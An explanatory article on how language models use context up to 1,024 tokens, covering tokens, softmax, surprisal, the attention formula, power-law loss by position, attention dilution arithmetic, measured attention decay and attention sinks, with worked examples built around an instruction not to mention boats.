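# How attention and recall in language models change over contexts of up to 1,024 tokens

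## What does a language model do with its context, and how long is 1,024 tokens?

A language model is a computer program that takes a text, called the context, and gives the probability of each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run a language model in a loop, each time picking one piece according to the probabilities and adding it to the context. Each piece of an answer can therefore depend on everything before it, including what the model has just written.

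### Tokens, probabilities and bits

A language model reads text as tokens, each of which can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. Spaces and capitals can change how a word is encoded. According to OpenAI's developer help page *Understanding and counting tokens*, "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can all have different encodings. Common words tend to be one token, while rare words tend to be split into several. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which splits into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn".

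How text is split into tokens matters when measuring the probability of a particular word, because the word may be encoded in more than one way or span several tokens. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, a study of words that a model is told not to mention, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) replaced or dropped every such word that was not a single token.

At each step the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it knows. These numbers are logits. They can be large or small, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results:

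probability of token i = e^(logit i) / sum of e^(logit j) over all tokens j

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, raising e to each logit gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change them. A token can also become more probable without any change in its own logit if the other logits fall.

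Probabilities of single words are often tiny, so researchers usually convert them to surprisal, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, measured in bits. A token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Each additional bit halves the probability, so a token with probability 1/16 has a surprisal of 4 bits. Multiplying probabilities adds their surprisals, so a word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. If the first of two tokens has probability 1/8 and the second has probability 1/2 given the first, the whole word has probability 1/16 and a surprisal of 3 + 1 = 4 bits. Raising an improbable token's logit by 1 multiplies its probability by almost e, which lowers its surprisal by about 1.44 bits.

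Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its probabilities fit real text better. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 and described it as "trained simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on instructions paired with good responses, so that it answers a request instead of merely continuing it. A base model treats "Do not mention boats" as one more line of text, and avoids boats only to the extent that writers in its training data avoided a subject after a line like that.

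### Layers, heads and the attention formula

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and revises those vectors in a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and then a small network processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute the logits for the next token. Since the small networks never mix positions, an early token can influence a later prediction only through attention.

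The attention step in a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned numbers. The translation model of Vaswani and colleagues had stacks of 6 layers, with 8 heads in each attention step. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and more than 1,000 heads in all, according to Mann and colleagues.

From each token's vector a head computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key of every token so far, turns the results into weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. In the usual notation:

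Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, with one row per token. The superscript T means that the rows and columns of K are swapped, so that every query is multiplied by every key. d is the number of entries in a key.

As an example, suppose the context is three tokens, "boats", "are" and "slow", and the head is working at "slow". Keys have four entries, so √d = 2, and the query at "slow" is (1, 2, 0, 1). To find its dot product with a key, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. For the key of "boats" below, this gives 1×2 + 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×0 = 4.

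| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boats | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| are | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |
| slow | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |

The weights are the same three numbers as in the toy vocabulary, because the same softmax is applied to the same three scores. (Some authors also call these attention scores logits, as the review *Machine Learning* (2025) does.) If the values are (10, 0) for "boats", (0, 10) for "are" and (5, 5) for "slow", the head's output is 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (5, 5), or about (7.9, 2.1). This is mostly the value of "boats", with some of the other two mixed in.

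Dividing by √d keeps the softmax from giving too much weight to one token. Without it, the scores in the example would be 4, 0 and 2, and "boats" would get 0.867 of the weight. Longer vectors make the problem worse. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries of queries and keys are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With 64 entries per key, as in their model, scores are typically about 8 away from zero, and a token whose score is 8 higher than another's gets nearly 3,000 times the weight. They suspected that training then stalls, because small changes to the scores hardly alter the output.

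A language model also has to keep later tokens out of the calculation, or during training it could copy the token it is meant to predict. It does this by setting their scores to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a weight of exactly 0.

The formula does not include distance. If "boats" were 1,000 tokens back with the same key, its score would still be 2. Order affects the result only because the model has a separate position encoding. An attention layer connects any two positions in a constant number of steps, whereas in the older recurrent networks a signal has to pass through every position in between. Vaswani and colleagues presented this as an advantage. They also noted that averaging over many tokens reduces the output's resolution, and they used several heads partly to offset this. Averaging also leads to attention dilution in long contexts, because a head's weights sum to 1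 and each token added to the context takes some weight from those already there.

Attention weights do not fully account for influence, though, because an early token can have an effect even when its weight is low. A head in an early layer can carry information from "boats" into the vector at "slow", and a head in a later layer can read it there while giving "boats" itself almost no weight.

### From two tokens to a thousand

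For English, OpenAI puts a token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a range for its Gemini models: 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens. These are rules of thumb, and other languages can differ a good deal. At three-quarters of a word per token, the lengths in question come out like this:

| Tokens | English words, roughly | What that holds |
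|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 or 2 | "Do not" |
| 16 | 12 | one short sentence |
| 128 | 96 | one paragraph |
| 1,024 | 770 | a page or two of print |

By Google's range, 1,024 tokens would be about 610 to 820 words. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* counts 11 tokens in Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", 476 in OpenAI's charter, and 1,695 in the US Declaration of Independence. So 1,024 tokens would hold the charter twice, or the first three-fifths of the Declaration.

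In 2019, GPT-2 could handle at most 1,024 tokens at once, a limit called the model's context window. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that the increase from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens was about the only change to the model between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Current windows are roughly a thousand times as long as GPT-2's. OpenAI's page for one of its 2026 models, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for each of the four Claude models it compares, including the cheapest.

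For a model of that kind, 1,024 tokens take up a tenth of one percent of the window, so an early word that loses its effect over that distance is still in the context. With GPT-2, the word may have dropped out, because 1,024 tokens of filler text fill the whole window and leave no room for an instruction before them.

### Why the lengths double

Experiments on distance often use lengths that double. Mann and colleagues, for example, varied the filler text after an instruction from 0 to 1,024 tokens in powers of two. A full series has twelve lengths: 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024.

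The lengths are spaced this way because the effects of distance often change steeply at first and then level off. Ten extra tokens are a large change to a context of five tokens but a negligible one to a context of a thousand. Suppose an effect halves with every ten tokens of filler. Twelve equally spaced lengths from 0 to 1,024 would be about 93 tokens apart, and by the second length the effect would have fallen to less than 0.2% of its starting size. The experiment would show the effect at zero and almost nothing at the other lengths, so it wouldn't show how the effect declined. With lengths that double, the effect would be at 76% of its starting size after 4 tokens, 33% after 16, 11% after 32 and about 1% after 64, so the whole decline would be visible.

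Spacing the lengths by equal ratios also suits an effect that fades slowly. For example, an effect that loses the same amount with each doubling would appear as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. But half of the range lies between the last two lengths, so if something changes abruptly at 700 tokens, the series can place it only somewhere between 512 and 1,024. Zero also has no logarithm, so the condition without filler has to be plotted apart from the line.

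### What "using the context" can mean

Whether a model uses its context is more than one question. Suppose a context opens with "The harbour office keeps its key in the blue drawer. Answer every question in French." and continues with 500 tokens about tides. We can ask whether the model still recalls where the key is, and separately whether it still answers in French.

To test whether the opening helps prediction, one can delete it and check whether the surprisal of the later text rises. Here it probably would not rise much, since a passage on tides is about as predictable without the key. Inspecting the attention heads shows how much weight still falls on "blue". Asking which drawer holds the key tests recall. To test reasoning, one has to add something, such as a sentence in which a clerk empties the blue drawer into the safe, and then ask where the key is now. One can also check whether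 the answer comes in French.

These results may disagree. A head can give "blue" a large weight and still add almost nothing to the output if the value vector at that position is close to zero. A model might name the drawer correctly and then miss the move to the safe, or get both right and answer in English. Evidence on one of these questions is at best indirect evidence on another, so a decline on one at 500 tokens does not show a decline on the others.

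An instruction such as "do not mention boats" forbids the word "boats" but also puts it into the context, where its presence can make the model more likely to use it. If the prohibition weakens over a few hundred tokens while this effect persists, the model could become more likely to write "boats" than if it had never been given the instruction.

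## How much does each doubling of the context help prediction?

To measure how much context helps prediction in general, researchers average a model's error in predicting the next token over thousands of texts and plot it against the number of tokens before it. The error falls steeply over the first few dozen tokens and slowly after that. In several recent models it is still falling at 1,024 tokens.

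These plots show the loss, which is the surprisal of the token that came next, averaged over the test texts. Researchers often compute it with natural logarithms, which gives nats instead of bits. One nat is 1.44 bits.

### Measuring loss by position

The usual method needs one pass through each text. The model gives a probability for the next token at every position, so a single text of 1,024 tokens yields a surprisal after 1 token of context, after 2, and so on. Averaging over many texts at each position gives the curve:

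loss after n tokens = average over texts of −log p(token n+1 | tokens 1 to n)

This compares different words at different positions. If every text starts at its first word, the early positions contain many titles and opening phrases, which may be easier or harder to predict than the middle of a page, regardless of how much context the model has. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, varied the starting point by deleting up to 100 characters from the front of each text, which partly reduces this problem.

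Another method, which takes more computation, keeps the predicted words the same and varies how much text comes before them. Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) did this for 220,000 tokens from books published before 1919 in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss in nats. A perplexity of 35 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 35 equally likely tokens.

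### From 16 tokens to 1,024

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with a 1,024-token context and found that, for a model of a given size, loss falls as a power law in the token's position. In a pure power law the loss is proportional to n^−γ for some exponent γ, so each doubling of n multiplies it by the same number, 2^−γ. Researchers found a power law in context length again in 2023, as *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) notes. Some fits add a floor. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, found that well-trained models on web pages and other text roughly follow

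loss ≈ C₀ + C / n^γ

where C₀ is the loss that would remain however long the context was. Each doubling then removes the same fraction of whatever lies above C₀.

For actual exponents we can turn to Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, who trained small models from scratch on two collections of text. They measured γ = 0.325 on TinyStories, a set of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, and 0.265 on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. A doubling therefore leaves 2^−0.325 = 0.80 of the fitted loss on TinyStories and 2^−0.265 = 0.83 on WikiText. If we set the loss at 16 tokens to 100 and carry the same exponents forward, we get:

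| Tokens of context | TinyStories: loss | Gain from the doubling | WikiText: loss | Gain from the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 32 | 79.8 | 20.2 | 83.2 | 16.8 |
| 64 | 63.7 | 16.1 | 69.3 | 13.9 |
| 128 | 50.9 | 12.8 | 57.6 | 11.7 |
| 256 | 40.6 | 10.3 | 48.0 | 9.6 |
| 512 | 32.4 | 8.2 | 39.9 | 8.1 |
| 1,024 | 25.9 | 6.5 | 33.2 | 6.7 |

Each doubling of the context helps prediction a little less than the one before, and the gain per added token falls much faster. On the WikiText figures, going from 16 to 32 tokens gains about one point per added token, while going from 512 to 1,024 gains about 0.013 points per added token, or about eighty times less.

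The lower rows are extrapolated and probably overstate the improvement. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the exponents to early tokens without subtracting a floor, and their models had only enough training data to make use of a few tens of tokens. Scheibner and colleagues followed four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters over much longer contexts and found that the late decline was much slower than short contexts would suggest.

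On web pages, the loss per character still kept falling until the context reached about 10,000 characters. At 4.79 characters per token, the figure reported for one of the models, this is about 2,100 tokens, so the loss was still falling well past 1,024 tokens. Poems were harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles, and their loss seemed to level off while the loss on the other two kept falling.

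Gains this small are also hard to measure. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) puts the noise in such curves at about 0.02 bits per character for long contexts, or roughly 0.1 bits per token. If the gain from 512 to 1,024 tokens is smaller than that, it would be visible only as part of a trend over many points.

Olsson and colleagues (2022) measured the benefit of longer context with a single number, the in-context learning score, which is the loss at token 500 minus the loss at token 50. A negative score means that the model predicts better with the longer context. For example, if the loss is 4.0 bits at token 50 and 3.4 bits at token 500, the score is −0.6 bits. Going from 50 to 500 tokens takes about 3.3 doublings, so in this example each doubling lowers the loss by about 0.18 bits on average.

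The score is convenient, but it can miss real improvement because it stays the same when a model improves equally at both positions. This matters in practice because Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models improve at early tokens as well as late ones. The context length used in training also matters. Even their modestly sized models trained on contexts of only 8 tokens could predict the very first tokens better than their largest 1,024-token models.

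### Why the curve flattens

Part of the reason is that words farther apart are less closely related. Cagnetta and colleagues measured how much more or less often pairs of tokens occur at a given distance than they would by chance, and tracked the strongest pattern in those statistics. Its strength fell with distance as a power law, with an exponent of 0.88 on TinyStories and, over roughly the first 32 tokens, 0.94 on WikiText. At these rates, each doubling of the distance reduces the pattern's strength to a little over half.

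Weak patterns are also harder to learn. The random error in estimating a pattern shrinks with the square root of the amount of training text, so a pattern half as strong takes four times as much text to detect. The measured exponents imply that a model needs about 3.4 times as much training text to double its useful context on TinyStories, and 3.7 times as much on WikiText. Models should therefore learn short-range patterns before longer ones. Kaplan and colleagues saw this during training, as did Scheibner and colleagues.

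A training context can be too long for the amount of data. Shi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with half its layers removed on between 200 million and 750 million tokens. For each amount of data, the loss rose again beyond a certain context length, and this length increased with more data.

However, pairs of tokens are a poor guide to how much a long passage contributes as a whole. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) estimated the mutual information between two adjacent blocks of text of equal length, which is how many bits knowing the first block takes off the total surprisal of the second. Using Llama 3.1 405B to predict old books and Wikipedia, it found that mutual information grew as a power law of block length over thousands of tokens.

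This is consistent with a flattening curve, because the total can grow while the amount per token shrinks. For example, the total might grow with the square root of length, which is close to what Hilberg estimated in 1990 from texts of up to 100 characters. Doubling both blocks would then give 1.41 times as many bits, spread over twice as many tokens, so each token would gain only 0.71 times as much as before.

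*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* attributes the slow decline in loss late in the context to uncertainty about the text's effective grammar, the particular rules that generate the text. Reading more of the text reduces this uncertainty. Scheibner and colleagues discuss a related possibility, in which a text has some hidden property that affects all its words, and the model estimates this property more precisely as it reads more. If so, much of the late gain comes from the accumulated text, with no single distant word contributing much. Experiments have not settled either account, and direct dependence on particular distant words would also produce a slow decline.

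### Removing and scrambling distant text

Earlier researchers tested how much context a model uses by shuffling or deleting everything beyond some distance. If the loss didn't change, the model was getting nothing from that text on average. Khandelwal and colleagues did this in 2018 with LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that was common before transformers. Their models used about 200 tokens of context, and word order mattered only within the last 50. Sun and colleagues report that Press and colleagues found in 2020 that the perplexity of a small transformer leveled off after about 1,000 tokens. Sun and colleagues then ran similar tests on larger models.

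One of these was the Routing Transformer, which has 490 million parameters and accepts up to 8,192 tokens. Its perplexity stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens of context. Shuffling the text beyond that distance, or replacing it with a passage from another book, hardly changed the average perplexity. Altering text closer to the predicted words raised perplexity more. In a simpler version, where each head could attend only to the previous 256 tokens, perplexity began to level off at about 1,000 tokens of context.

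The Routing Transformer made some use of distant text that the average didn't show. It got better at predicting words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and worse when Sun and colleagues deleted those earlier occurrences. In one novel, the model followed the chapter numbering. When they changed the previous heading, 2,300 tokens back, from "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", the loss on the "V" of the next heading rose by more than 10. If the loss is in nats, that makes the token over 20,000 times less probable.

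Sun and colleagues concluded that the language models they tested use distant context rarely and mostly in superficial ways, such as copying. That was a fair conclusion in 2021 for distances beyond 2,000 tokens. It is little evidence about distances below 1,024 tokens, where their own results show prediction error still falling over most of the range. The models that Scheibner and colleagues tested in 2025 kept improving up to about 2,000 tokens on web pages, though the gain from longer context may differ between web pages and old novels.

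### A transformer with a fading memory

If distant words contribute so little on average, a model might do just as well if they faded. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, built such a model. They used a small GPT-2-style design with 6 layers and 13.7 million parameters, and multiplied each attention weight after the softmax by a retention factor that depends on distance. Retention is 1 for the most recent E tokens, which they call the echoic buffer, and after that

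retention at distance d = 1 − ((d − E + 1) / (n − E))^(1/(eα))

Here n is the length of the context window and α sets the speed of the decay. In the main setting, E is 10 and α is 2, so the exponent is 0.184. Retention falls to 57% one hundredth of the way into the rest of the window, to 35% a tenth of the way in, and to 12% at the halfway point.

Without the buffer, the fading made the models worse. They produced many spelling errors, apparently because even the earlier tokens of the same word were fading. With a buffer of 5 or 10 tokens, they had a lower loss than ordinary models that started from the same random numbers and saw the same data in the same order. With a buffer of 10, the loss was 0.0135 nats lower when the training text was 10 million words long and 0.0207 nats lower when it was 100 million.

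These differences are tiny, about the size of those between two training runs of the same model, but they were consistent across runs. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, rose by 1.0 and 2.3 percentage points respectively. Oddly, the models with fading memory were worse at predicting how long people take to read each word.

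Thamma and Heilbron think the fading helps because the model no longer has to learn from data that most dependencies in language are local. They expect the benefit to shrink for models trained on billions or trillions of words, and they caution that results might differ for novels or computer code. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary transformers forget, since Thamma and Heilbron added the forgetting themselves. But it shows that average loss can improve while a model's access to distant words gets worse, so average loss is a poor test of that access.

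### Why a small average gain can hide a large effect

Suppose the text more than 100 tokens back makes no difference to the prediction of 990 out of 1,000 tokens, but lowers the surprisal of the other 10 from 14 bits to 2. Each of those 10 tokens becomes 4,096 times more probable, but the average loss falls by only 0.12 bits, which is barely more than the noise in the long-context measurements above.

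In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took tokens that a model predicted correctly and confidently with the full context, then looked for the shortest stretch of recent text that still gave the right answer with a clear lead over the alternatives. For 75–80% of these tokens, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. This held for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on documents of 1,000 tokens and on much longer ones.

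The remaining 20–25% needed more, and the true share may be higher. Vakilian and colleagues kept only tokens that the model got right, which left out the difficult ones, many of which could well depend on distant text. They also improved answers to questions about long texts by detecting where distant context mattered and raising the probability of the tokens it favoured. This suggests that the models had picked up more from the distant text than their ordinary output showed.

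Scheibner and colleagues found that uncertainty also falls unevenly. As the context grows, more tokens become almost perfectly predictable, while uncertainty about the rest declines slowly. The two changes contribute about equally to the fall in average uncertainty. LongPPL addresses this unevenness by measuring perplexity only on tokens that depend on distant text. It predicts scores on long-context tests more reliably than ordinary perplexity, according to the survey *Context Scaling* (2026).

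Vakilian and colleagues also looked beyond the most probable token, comparing the model's whole distribution over next tokens with and without the earlier text. They used a distance that is 0 when the two distributions are identical. By this measure, predictions needed more context, and under the stricter of two thresholds, 0.1, many needed either very little of the context or nearly all of it. Even this measure can miss an effect on one particular word.

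Suppose that a distant mention of boats raises the probability of "boats" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and leaves the other tokens in the same proportions. The surprisal of "boats" falls by 3.3 bits, but the distance between the two distributions is less than 0.02. The test would class the distant mention as irrelevant, so anyone studying a single word has to measure its probability directly.

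## What happens to attention on an early token as text is added?

An early token loses less weight to attention dilution the further its score is above the others. With a large lead, it still has most of its weight at 1,024 tokens, but a moderate lead isn't enough to prevent it from losing most of its weight by then. In small models, average attention falls steeply over the first 50 tokens of distance, but it is much less clear that this fall affects the models' predictions.

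### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose the token "boats" appears in an instruction at the start of the context. In one attention head, n other tokens all have the same score s, and "boats" has the score s + g. (The score is the input to the softmax, after the division by √d.) The head then gives "boats"

weight = e^(s+g) / (e^(s+g) + n·e^s) = e^g / (e^g + n)

Since s cancels, only the lead g and the number of competitors n matter.

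| Competitors (n) | g = 2 | g = 5 | g = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 128 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 1,024 | 0.007 | 0.13 | 0.74 |

The weight is one half when n equals e^g, which is about 7 tokens for g = 2, 148 for g = 5 and 2,981 for g = 8. Doubling the context barely reduces the weight on "boats" while n is far below e^g, but nearly halves it once n is far above. With a lead of 2, the weight therefore falls steeply almost from the start, while with a lead of 8 it doesn't reach that steep decline within 1,024 tokens.

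Solving the formula for g gives the lead that a token needs to hold a weight w:

g = ln n + ln(w / (1 − w))

Doubling n, the number of competing tokens, adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the lead required to keep any given attention weight. For "boats" to keep a weight of one half, its lead must be 2.77 against 16 competing tokens, 4.85 against 128 and 6.93 against 1,024.

Trained heads do reach leads of this size, at least in the special case of a marker at the start of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B give this marker more than 0.8 of their attention on average. By the formula, a weight of 0.8 requires a lead of 6.0 against 100 competitors and 8.3 against 1,000.

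Barbero and colleagues report a 2024 proof by Veličković and colleagues that attention must spread out in long enough contexts, because a fixed vocabulary limits how far apart attention scores can be. The proof doesn't imply that 1,024 tokens is long enough.

### Unequal competitors and selective heads

In real text, competing tokens have unequal scores, and one high-scoring token can reduce an early token's weight more than a hundred ordinary ones. If "boats" scores 5 higher than each of 128 competing tokens, its weight is 0.54. Another 128 ordinary tokens would lower this to 0.37. One token that scores as high as "boats", perhaps a second mention of boats, would lower it to 0.35. So 200 tokens about harbours may well dilute attention to an instruction about boats more than 200 tokens about tax law would.

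Even ordinary variation in the competitors' scores makes dilution worse, because scores above the average raise the sum more than scores below it lower it. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and g is the lead over their average, 128 competitors dilute attention about as much as 946 that all have the average score.

Nearby tokens also tend to get more weight than distant ones. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention, averaged over heads in Qwen2.5-7B and a long-context version of Llama-3-8B, was highest on the current token and its nearest neighbours. Some models build a penalty for distance into the attention scores. Adding filler text after "boats" may therefore reduce the word's score advantage over other tokens, as well as increase the number of tokens that share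 the attention.

Heads also differ in what they select. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model, that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start. No single value of g describes such a head, because the lead depends on which token is attending.

### Measured attention from 5 to 95 tokens back

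Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, ran six experiments on small base models. In the first, they chose 30 random positions in each of 100 Wikipedia passages, cut to at most 512 tokens. At each position, they recorded the attention weight on the token a given distance back and averaged it over all layers and heads. They repeated this with ten random seeds. The models were GPT-2 (12 layers), Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers), and OPT-1.3B (24 layers), an older open model from Meta.

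| Distance in tokens | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0184 | 0.0110 | 0.0113 |
| 10 | 0.0089 | 0.0061 | 0.0070 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0037 | 0.0048 |
| 50 | 0.0019 | 0.0016 | 0.0024 |
| 80 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 | 0.0021 |
| 95 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 | 0.0022 |

Between distances of 5 and 50 tokens, attention fell by 90% in GPT-2, 85% in Llama and 79% in OPT, then stayed nearly flat. The models with more layers lost attention more slowly, but depth may not be the reason, because there were only three models and they also differed in size and position encoding.

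Attention jumped at a distance of exactly 100. In GPT-2 it returned to 85% of its value at a distance of 5, while it rose to 2.6 times that value in OPT and 3.7 times in Llama. Dangal and Shakya traced the jump to their sampling and excluded that distance from their analysis. The measured token there could be the first one in the text, and first tokens receive a lot of attention whatever they are. The same mistake could make attention falsely appear to recover in any measurements that include the first token.

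The fall with distance in these curves mostly reflects a preference for nearby tokens, rather than the dilution described by the formula. At any one position, all earlier tokens face the same competitors, so dilution alone would not give a token 5 places back more attention than one 50 places back. Dangal and Shakya warn that part of the fall may be arithmetic, because a token can be 50 places back only at positions with at least 50 tokens before them, where every share is smaller. If they had sampled every eligible position in full 512-token texts, a head with even attention would have shown a 44% fall between distances 5 and 50. The falls they measured are much larger, so this effect cannot fully explain them.

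The average also doesn't show how attention varies between heads. GPT-2 has 144 heads, and their mean weight at a distance of 50 was 0.0019. That mean could come from every head giving the token 0.0019, or from one head giving it 0.27 and the others nothing. The second case could matter a great deal for recall.

### Testing whether the fall in attention matters

In their next four experiments, Dangal and Shakya studied function words, a term they use for articles, prepositions and punctuation. They suspected that these words pass information along a text in short hops, so a distant word can still have an effect after direct attention on it has fallen.

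To test this, they chose a content word as the target and replaced all function words of one kind, such as prepositions, with line breaks in the stretch of text before it. As a control, they replaced the same number of content words. In OPT, replacing prepositions lowered the target's probability by 0.064 when the stretch was 5 tokens long and by about 0.095 when it was 60 or more. The drop was larger than in the control at 16 of 21 distances. At most distances, GPT-2 depended no more on function words than on other words, and none of the Llama results remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Identical runs sometimes differed by a factor of two, so the figures are imprecise.

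A third experiment added commas between neighbouring content words as a rough way of marking clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80, the commas lowered the target's probability by 0.007, while the same number of random content words lowered it by 0.029. The random words were added at random places, so the difference may be due as much to position as to the commas. The fourth experiment found that 96–98% of other tokens have a function word within its assumed reach. This mostly reflects how common function words are in English, because the reach assumed for articles and punctuation rested on weak results.

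In the fifth experiment, Dangal and Shakya changed attention directly by adding a bonus of up to 2 to the attention score of every function word, in every head. With the largest bonus, mean attention on function words 5 tokens back rose by 16% in OPT and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B. Prediction didn't improve in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, as it should have if it were limited by attention on these words. OPT did a little better at short distances and a little worse at long ones, for a net change of about zero. The larger Llama-3.2-3B got worse, though with only two seeds.

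This is some evidence that more attention does not necessarily mean better use of the context, but it has two gaps. First, the rise in attention was confirmed only at a distance of 5. The bonus also gave no benefit at distances of 40 to 90, but it may have had little effect on attention there. Second, the bonus went to function words. More attention to a word like "boats" might help even if more attention to "of" does not.

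The last experiment tested recall. Each text contained four similar facts about invented names, with filler between them. Dangal and Shakya checked whether the model ranked the right name above the other three. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Llama-3.2-1B and OPT both scored about 36% when the fact was 10 tokens back. At 80 tokens, Llama scored 58.5% and OPT 84%. GPT-2 stayed below 25% throughout.

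They conclude that the rate at which attention decays does not predict retrieval, and that model size matters more. The comparison between models doesn't support this well. GPT-2 lost attention fastest and recalled worst, Llama was in the middle on both, and OPT lost attention most slowly and recalled best, as one would expect if decay did matter. With only three models, though, this match could easily be chance. Changes within individual models support their conclusion better. Between 10 and 80 tokens, mean attention fell by more than two-thirds in both Llama and OPT while recall rose. However, moving the fact further back also changed the spacing between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

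All of these models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters and none is instruction-tuned, so the results may not carry over to current chatbots.

### Attention sinks

The first token's pull on attention, which spoiled the measurement at a distance of 100, is a general feature of transformers. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found it while trying to save memory by keeping only the keys and values of recent tokens. When Llama-2-13B read a long book with only the last 1,024 tokens available, its perplexity was 5,158, so its predictions were useless. With the first four tokens and the last 1,020 available, its perplexity fell to 5.40.

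Perplexity was still only 5.60 when line breaks replaced those four tokens, so their content mattered little. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks and attributed them to the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. In their explanation, the surplus weight goes to the first tokens because every later position can attend to them. If those tokens are removed, the surplus goes to tokens whose values do affect the output. In Llama-2-7B, all but the first two layers attended heavily to the first token, even in sentences of 16 tokens.

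If a prompt opens with the instruction "Do not mention boats", a large attention weight on "Do" may be there because the token is serving as a sink, and a line break in its place might get almost as much. Many models put a special start marker before the text, and the marker then serves as the sink. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model that always had this marker in first position. When they removed it at test time, the sink vanished and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

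In the apostrophe head of Gemma 7B, the start marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head changes the current token's vector very little until an apostrophe appears.

Barbero and colleagues argue that this protects the model from mixing its tokens together too much. When they swapped one word in a prompt for another, such as "greatest" for "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B without the start marker than with it. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text but with different context lengths. Models trained on contexts of 128 tokens developed almost no sink, while those trained on longer contexts developed strong ones. They think sinks may be a necessary side effect of training on long contexts.

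Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, disagree that sinks are necessary. They suppressed sinks without making language modelling worse, and they think the sink's function is to bias some heads towards short-range dependencies. Under both views, the lengths used in training affect how strong the sink becomes.

### What a sink does to dilution

A strong sink changes the dilution formula, because it adds one very large competitor that is there at every length. Suppose "boats" leads the filler by 5 and the sink leads it by 8. The head's attention then divides like this:

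| Filler tokens | Sink | "boats" | All filler together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.948 | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| 1,024 | 0.718 | 0.036 | 0.247 |

Without the sink, the weight on "boats" would fall from 0.90 to 0.13. With it, the weight starts low and falls by only about a quarter, since most of the filler's weight comes from the sink. This small drop understates the effect of the added text, because the weight on "boats" relative to the filler falls just as far as it does without the sink, from about nine times the filler's total to about a seventh of it. If the sink's value is close to zero, the head's output changes from mostly about boats to mostly about the filler.

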